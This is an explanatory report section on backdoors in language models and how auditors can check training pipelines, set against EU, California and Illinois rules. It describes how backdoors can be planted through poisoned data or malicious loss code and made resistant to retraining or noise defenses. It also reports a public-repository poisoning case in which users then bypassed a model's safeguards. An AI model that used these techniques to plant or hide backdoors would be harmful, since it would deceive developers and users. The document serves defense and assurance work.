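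### How far the proof reaches

The white-box proof covers only two kinds of model, both with a single hidden layer whose random weights never change. In a modern network, training adjusts the starting weights hundreds of thousands of times, and nobody has proved that this kind of backdoor would survive those changes. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a "proof of concept" and leave the question open. The backdoor also has a practical weakness, because its trigger is the same small change for every input, and anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy it.

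The proof shows that no test can find every possible backdoor, assuming the cryptography is secure. But an attacker who adds a term to a language model's loss may not get the same protection, and the scanners described above found many backdoors that researchers had planted by training.

By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide a backdoor that a model learns only from the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule.

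Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the key was simple, but neither side did better than chance when the key was designed to make the rule cryptographically hard.

The theorem excludes attackers who tamper with random numbers or write a backdoor directly into the weights, so it doesn't contradict the earlier proof. It probably applies to many loss-computation attacks, because they also teach the backdoor through labelled examples. But the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, so Kaneko's result is most useful after somebody has found the backdoor. A tester can't use it to determine whether a model has one.

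### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Developers don't need to detect a backdoor if they can remove it. Taylor and colleagues found removal easier than detection in their game. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was less useful for telling them apart. But the testers knew which tasks to train on. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't show the model the right response to it, and training on clean tasks barely weakened the backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues planted.

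Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient descent no longer changes it. Another defense they considered, adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But an attacker who knows how much noise the developer will add can design the backdoor to use a larger change.

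*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that provably removes some backdoors, including ones that nobody can detect. The paper compares the method to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They start from an old method for correcting a faulty program. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, a user can pick a random number, say 30, and have the program work out 7 + 30 = 37 and 5 − 30 = 75. The program then adds 37 and 75 to get 12. Each of the three steps is correct 85% of the time, so the final answer is right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of a mistake becomes very small, even though the user never finds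 out which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same approach can protect a model that predicts a quantity. If the true answers follow a nearly linear rule, the user can calculate the prediction for one input from the model's predictions for several others. The user chooses those other inputs at random, so that each looks like an ordinary input, where the model is usually right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one applicant's tax return has little influence on the result, because the user never submits that return to the model. The method requires no access to the weights and does not depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

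The approach makes strong assumptions about the task. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to certain yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a simple formula of this kind for recognising a cat or continuing a paragraph. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

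The method also works only if the random inputs can combine into the one the user cares about. In the two-weight model, every ordinary input has x₂ = 0, so no sum of them can equal (1, 1). The method therefore could not correct the model's answer to the triggered input, even though the true rule is linear.

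## What should an AI assurance report ask for and claim?

Each check described so far covers part of the training pipeline, so an assurance report has to state which claims its evidence supports. Current rules give auditors limited help with this because most concern data, and those that go further rarely mention the code that trains the model.

### What current rules require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, says developers must consider where their training, validation and testing data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what is missing from it and whether it could lead to discrimination. The datasets must also be as free of errors as possible. A developer could do all of this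 well while malicious loss code ran in its pipeline, because the requirements do not cover the program that reads the data.

Article 15 comes closer. Its April 2026 wording, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures, "where appropriate", against attacks on the training dataset and on pre-trained components, but does not name training code. The same paragraph more broadly requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its outputs. That might cover an outsider who breaks into a build system, but it is less clear that it covers an employee with permission to edit the loss function.

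*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these cybersecurity provisions. When the European Commission proposed amending the Act, it also cited a lack of harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), developers now have until 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to meet the duties for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III.

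The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013, set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data, including a high-level summary of the datasets. Under both laws, the public gets the developer's own account of the data but no evidence about the training code.

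Voluntary guidance covers more of the pipeline. NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) adapts the agency's secure software development advice to generative AI, including how to protect code, training data and weights from tampering. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, focuses on provenance, hashes, signatures and trusted infrastructure for data. OWASP says that data, code, configuration and parameters all need extra protection. It adds that ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, does not explicitly cover the development environment, so companies have to add their training data and model weights to the list of assets they protect.

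Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The audits start a year later and apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor must check every year whether it has complied with the law's requirements for that framework.

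The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to address how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company. An auditor could take this to include malicious training code, since such code changes the weights. But the Act does not make this explicit, and a change made during an approved training job might look authorised. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. If a company's framework barely mentions training code, its auditor may have little to test.

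| Rule or guidance | Status in October 2026 | Data | Code | Training environment | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Law; applies to Annex III systems from December 2027 | Origin, labels, errors, gaps and bias | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies to Annex III systems from December 2027 | Measures against poisoning | Not named | Not named, but the general security duty may cover it | Accuracy and robustness |
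| EU summary of training content | Law; applies to new general-purpose models | Public summary | No | No | No |
| California AB 2013 | Law; first deadline was January 2026 | Public documentation | No | No | No |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary | Integrity checks | Protection and review | Secure development environment | Testing |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | Provenance, hashes and signatures | Little | Trusted infrastructure for data | Little |
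| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in January 2028 | No | Not named | Protection of unreleased weights | Assessments of catastrophic risk |

### Is data poisoning the main threat?

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a system's behaviour, and they propose four approaches to protecting it.

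Infrastructure security is meant to prevent tampering. A company would regularly compare a hash of the weights it serves with a reference hash, require several people to approve each deployment, and restrict who can change datasets or the filters that screen them. It would also run known malicious samples through the filters. If a filter missed them, somebody might have tampered with it.

Data auditing includes filtering, provenance records and attempts to trace behaviour back to training records. Model auditing means black-box and white-box tests, which Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run at every checkpoint, not just on the finished model. Under AI control, the company monitors the model in use, limits what it can do without approval and isolates it from other systems, in case a compromised model gets through anyway. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four approaches underdeveloped and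 recommend using them together.

They call data poisoning the primary attack route, partly because an outsider can poison pretraining data. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, used for training. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

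Banerjee and Aarne give most other routes a lower priority because of "their relative ease of detection". Their examples involve direct damage to the weights. Setting weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, and adding random noise causes a sudden rise in the loss compared with earlier checkpoints. They do worry that an attacker could train a poisoned model separately and replace the real one with it. They also think attackers could plausibly add bugs to slow down training, but they leave this out of scope.

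Malicious loss code doesn't fit this argument well. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's main test, the backdoored model was exactly as accurate on ordinary pictures as the model without the backdoor. Checkpoints may not show a sudden change either, because code that runs from the first step affects all of them. Banerjee and Aarne contrast data poisoning with a code modification "that security tools can flag", but four static analysis tools missed the malicious model code in *Secret Stealing Attacks*. The model also learns a backdoor from loss code, just as it learns one from poisoned data.

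Their ranking is more convincing for pretraining. Anyone can publish a web page, but few people can edit a frontier company's loss code, and there is still no well-known, confirmed case of a backdoor planted that way. The ranking is less convincing for the later stages of training, where Banerjee and Aarne say attackers usually need inside access to poison the data. Someone with that access may also be able to change the code instead, and a data filter would not detect that.

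Their list of likely attackers also suggests that code deserves more attention. They consider nation-states the most likely, and say these could recruit insiders or compromise suppliers. Junior engineers and misaligned AI agents could have direct access to the training infrastructure. Of the attackers listed, only terrorist organisations seem largely confined to poisoning public datasets.

A developer that already screens its data would probably gain more from testing its loss code than from buying a slightly better filter, even if poisoning is the most common attack. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, poisoned data caused more backdoors overall, but among models that had passed the data audit, compromised code was about three times as common a cause as poisoned data. A developer that trains on unscreened web pages should probably start with the data.

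Many of Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations would help against both kinds of attack. They want more research on training runs that auditors can repeat exactly. They also consider recording the weights, gradients, optimiser state, random seeds and data at every update, though they warn about the storage this would need. They say much less about reviewing the training code.

They also want the US government to fund exercises that could help settle the dispute, in which security companies attack copies of training pipelines. The attackers would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then get less in each round, to show which defences are enough. If the exercises included malicious changes to the loss code, they would also provide evidence of how often reviewers catch those changes.

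### Which evidence supports which claim?

The table separates claims that people often combine in one statement about a model's integrity.

| Claim | Evidence | Trusted base | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records are sound | Hashes, repeated labelling, and a search for poison | The auditor, the screening tools and the documents on where the data came from | Poison that looks ordinary, or that was already there when someone wrote the manifest |
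| The model trained on these records and no others | A training transcript, with parts of the run repeated | The repeat run's software, and the way the auditor chose which parts to repeat | A few extra records whose effect is within the tolerance |
| The reviewed code is what ran | Package hashes, build provenance, and attestation or a repeat run | The build service, the compilers, and the chip's signing key or the verifier's machine | A stolen key, or a malicious library on both the trainer's and the verifier's machines |
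| The code does only what it should | Manual review, tests of losses and gradients, and comparison with a second implementation | The reviewers, the expected test values and any libraries that both versions use | Code that stays inactive during tests, or a flaw that reviewers miss |
| The model shows no hidden behaviour in these tests | Test inputs, results, and the results of the same tests on models with known backdoors | The test software, and proof that the tested weights are the deployed ones | For this limited claim, a faulty test or the wrong weights; an untested trigger defeats only a broader claim |
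| People are using the model that the auditor tested | Hashes of the tested and deployed files | The machine that serves the model and the program that reports the hash | Someone replacing the model after the check, or a false report |

These claims could form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a training run would give the evidence for each claim and show where there is none. This matters because uncertainty adds up across claims. If each of the six claims had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%.

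### An invented example: a bank's loan model

Suppose a bank wants a language model to read personal loan applications and decide which ones can skip manual review. The bank downloads an open model with 8 billion weights, along with the code that defines it. It then fine-tunes the model on 60,000 past applications, which it has always kept on its own systems.

The auditor finds that every file matches the bank's manifest. Loan officers relabel 2,000 randomly chosen records and agree with 97% of the stored labels. The auditor also reads 3,000 records chosen at random and finds no poison, then signs this statement:

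> We audited the data used to train the bank's loan model and found no evidence of tampering. The model is therefore free of backdoors and safe to use.

The first sentence claims too much, because the auditor saw only the fine-tuning data. At 500 tokens per record, that is 30 million tokens. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the auditor examined records containing about 0.0002% of the text that shaped it. The second sentence would not follow even if the auditor had examined all the text, because the audit did not cover the code. A more accurate statement would be:

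> We examined the 60,000 records the bank stored for fine-tuning. Every file matched the bank's manifest. Loan officers agreed with 97% of the labels in a random sample of 2,000. We read 3,000 randomly chosen records and found no poison. Assuming we would have recognised any poisoned record we read, we are 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the records are poisoned. We did not examine the downloaded model, the data or code used to create it, the bank's fine-tuning code or its machines. We also did not verify that the bank trained the model on these records. We give no opinion on whether the model has a backdoor.

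Even 0.1% would be about 60 records, so the bank might want the auditor to read more records. The statement also shows where the auditor has no evidence. The bank could begin to fill those gaps with the following checks, listed from cheapest to most expensive. The staff times are guesses for this example.

1. Compare the hashes of the downloaded files with the publisher's, and the deployed weights with the final checkpoint (one hour). The first comparison should include the configuration, the code and the files that split text into tokens, because, as OWASP notes, a change to any file the model needs may alter what it does.
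2. Compare every installed package with the pinned version, and use a program to check that its build record names the right source (half a day).
3. Repeat the fine-tuning on a clean machine with freshly installed software, the same type of GPU and the same random seed (one day). If the weights differ, the bank's original run may have used different code or data.
4. Test the loss and gradients against values that somebody has worked out by hand, using a partly trained model (two days).
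5. Replace the downloaded model code with a standard version from a trusted library, or have someone read it and explain every unusual step (three days).
6. Run a backdoor scanner and behavioural tests on both the original download and the fine-tuned model (one week). If only the fine-tuned model raises an alarm, the bank should suspect its own training run first.
7. Have a second team write its own fine-tuning code and compare individual updates (several weeks).

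The repeat run is cheap because the job is small. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so three passes over 30 million tokens would take

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (9 \times 10^7) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. That is about three GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The bank must have saved the seed, settings and package versions, though, or it will have nothing exact to repeat.

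The bank would learn little from these checks about how the publisher trained the original model. The hashes could match even if the publisher itself had released a model with a backdoor, and the scanner might miss the backdoor. The bank could ask the publisher for its own assurance report or choose a model from a publisher that provides one.

The bank could also limit the damage a backdoor could do, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend as part of AI control. Suppose loan officers review a random 5% of the applications that the model lets through. If a criminal used the backdoor on 60 applications, the officers would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would still have to recognise it as a bad loan, and the others might already have cost the bank money. The bank could catch more by having a model from a different developer check the same applications.

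### Who can do this work?

The bank's auditor has an advantage over a frontier AI company's auditor, because much of the bank's training software is public. A frontier company's training code may contain some of its most valuable trade secrets. The Illinois law gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but lets the company ban them from taking notes or copies and require them to work on its premises. An auditor could read the code under those conditions, but to test it or repeat part of a run, they would also need a machine at the company that they had reason to trust.

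Companies also have security reasons for secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters confidential so attackers cannot design poisoned data to get past them. They suggest dividing the work among teams so no insider understands the whole system, although they acknowledge this would slow the work. An auditor needs to understand how the parts fit together, which would make the auditor's notes and computers attractive targets.

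Redaction limits what the public learns from an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, so readers may be able to tell whether the auditor looked at training code, unless the company redacts that part.

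The Act also bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may feel pressure to please it in order to be hired again the following year. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors. Even the current rules faced opposition, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that New York dropped a similar audit requirement from its own AI law after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

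An outside evaluator who worked inside the company throughout a training run could see more than an annual auditor, including which packages each job loads, and could choose parts of the run to repeat without warning. But someone who works alongside the engineers every day may become reluctant to accuse them, and the company could withdraw access. The evaluator would need a contract that guarantees access and a way to report problems to someone outside the company.

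Assurance levels can help readers compare reports. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. Banerjee and Aarne propose three levels, based on the strength of the attacker that a company can resist. The lowest covers groups of about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, the middle covers about 100 people working for roughly a year with up to $10 million, and the highest covers 1,000 people working for several years with nearly $1 billion. A report could give both ratings, since an auditor might have excellent access to a company that could stop only weak attackers.

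Cost is a bigger obstacle for frontier models than for the bank, which can repeat its whole fine-tuning run for far less than it would pay someone to compare the results. If a frontier training run cost $100 million, repeating 3% of it would cost about $3 million, before the auditor's fee. The Illinois law does not require such a check, and its maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster. A frontier company therefore has little legal incentive to pay for one, although customers could make it a condition of buying the model.
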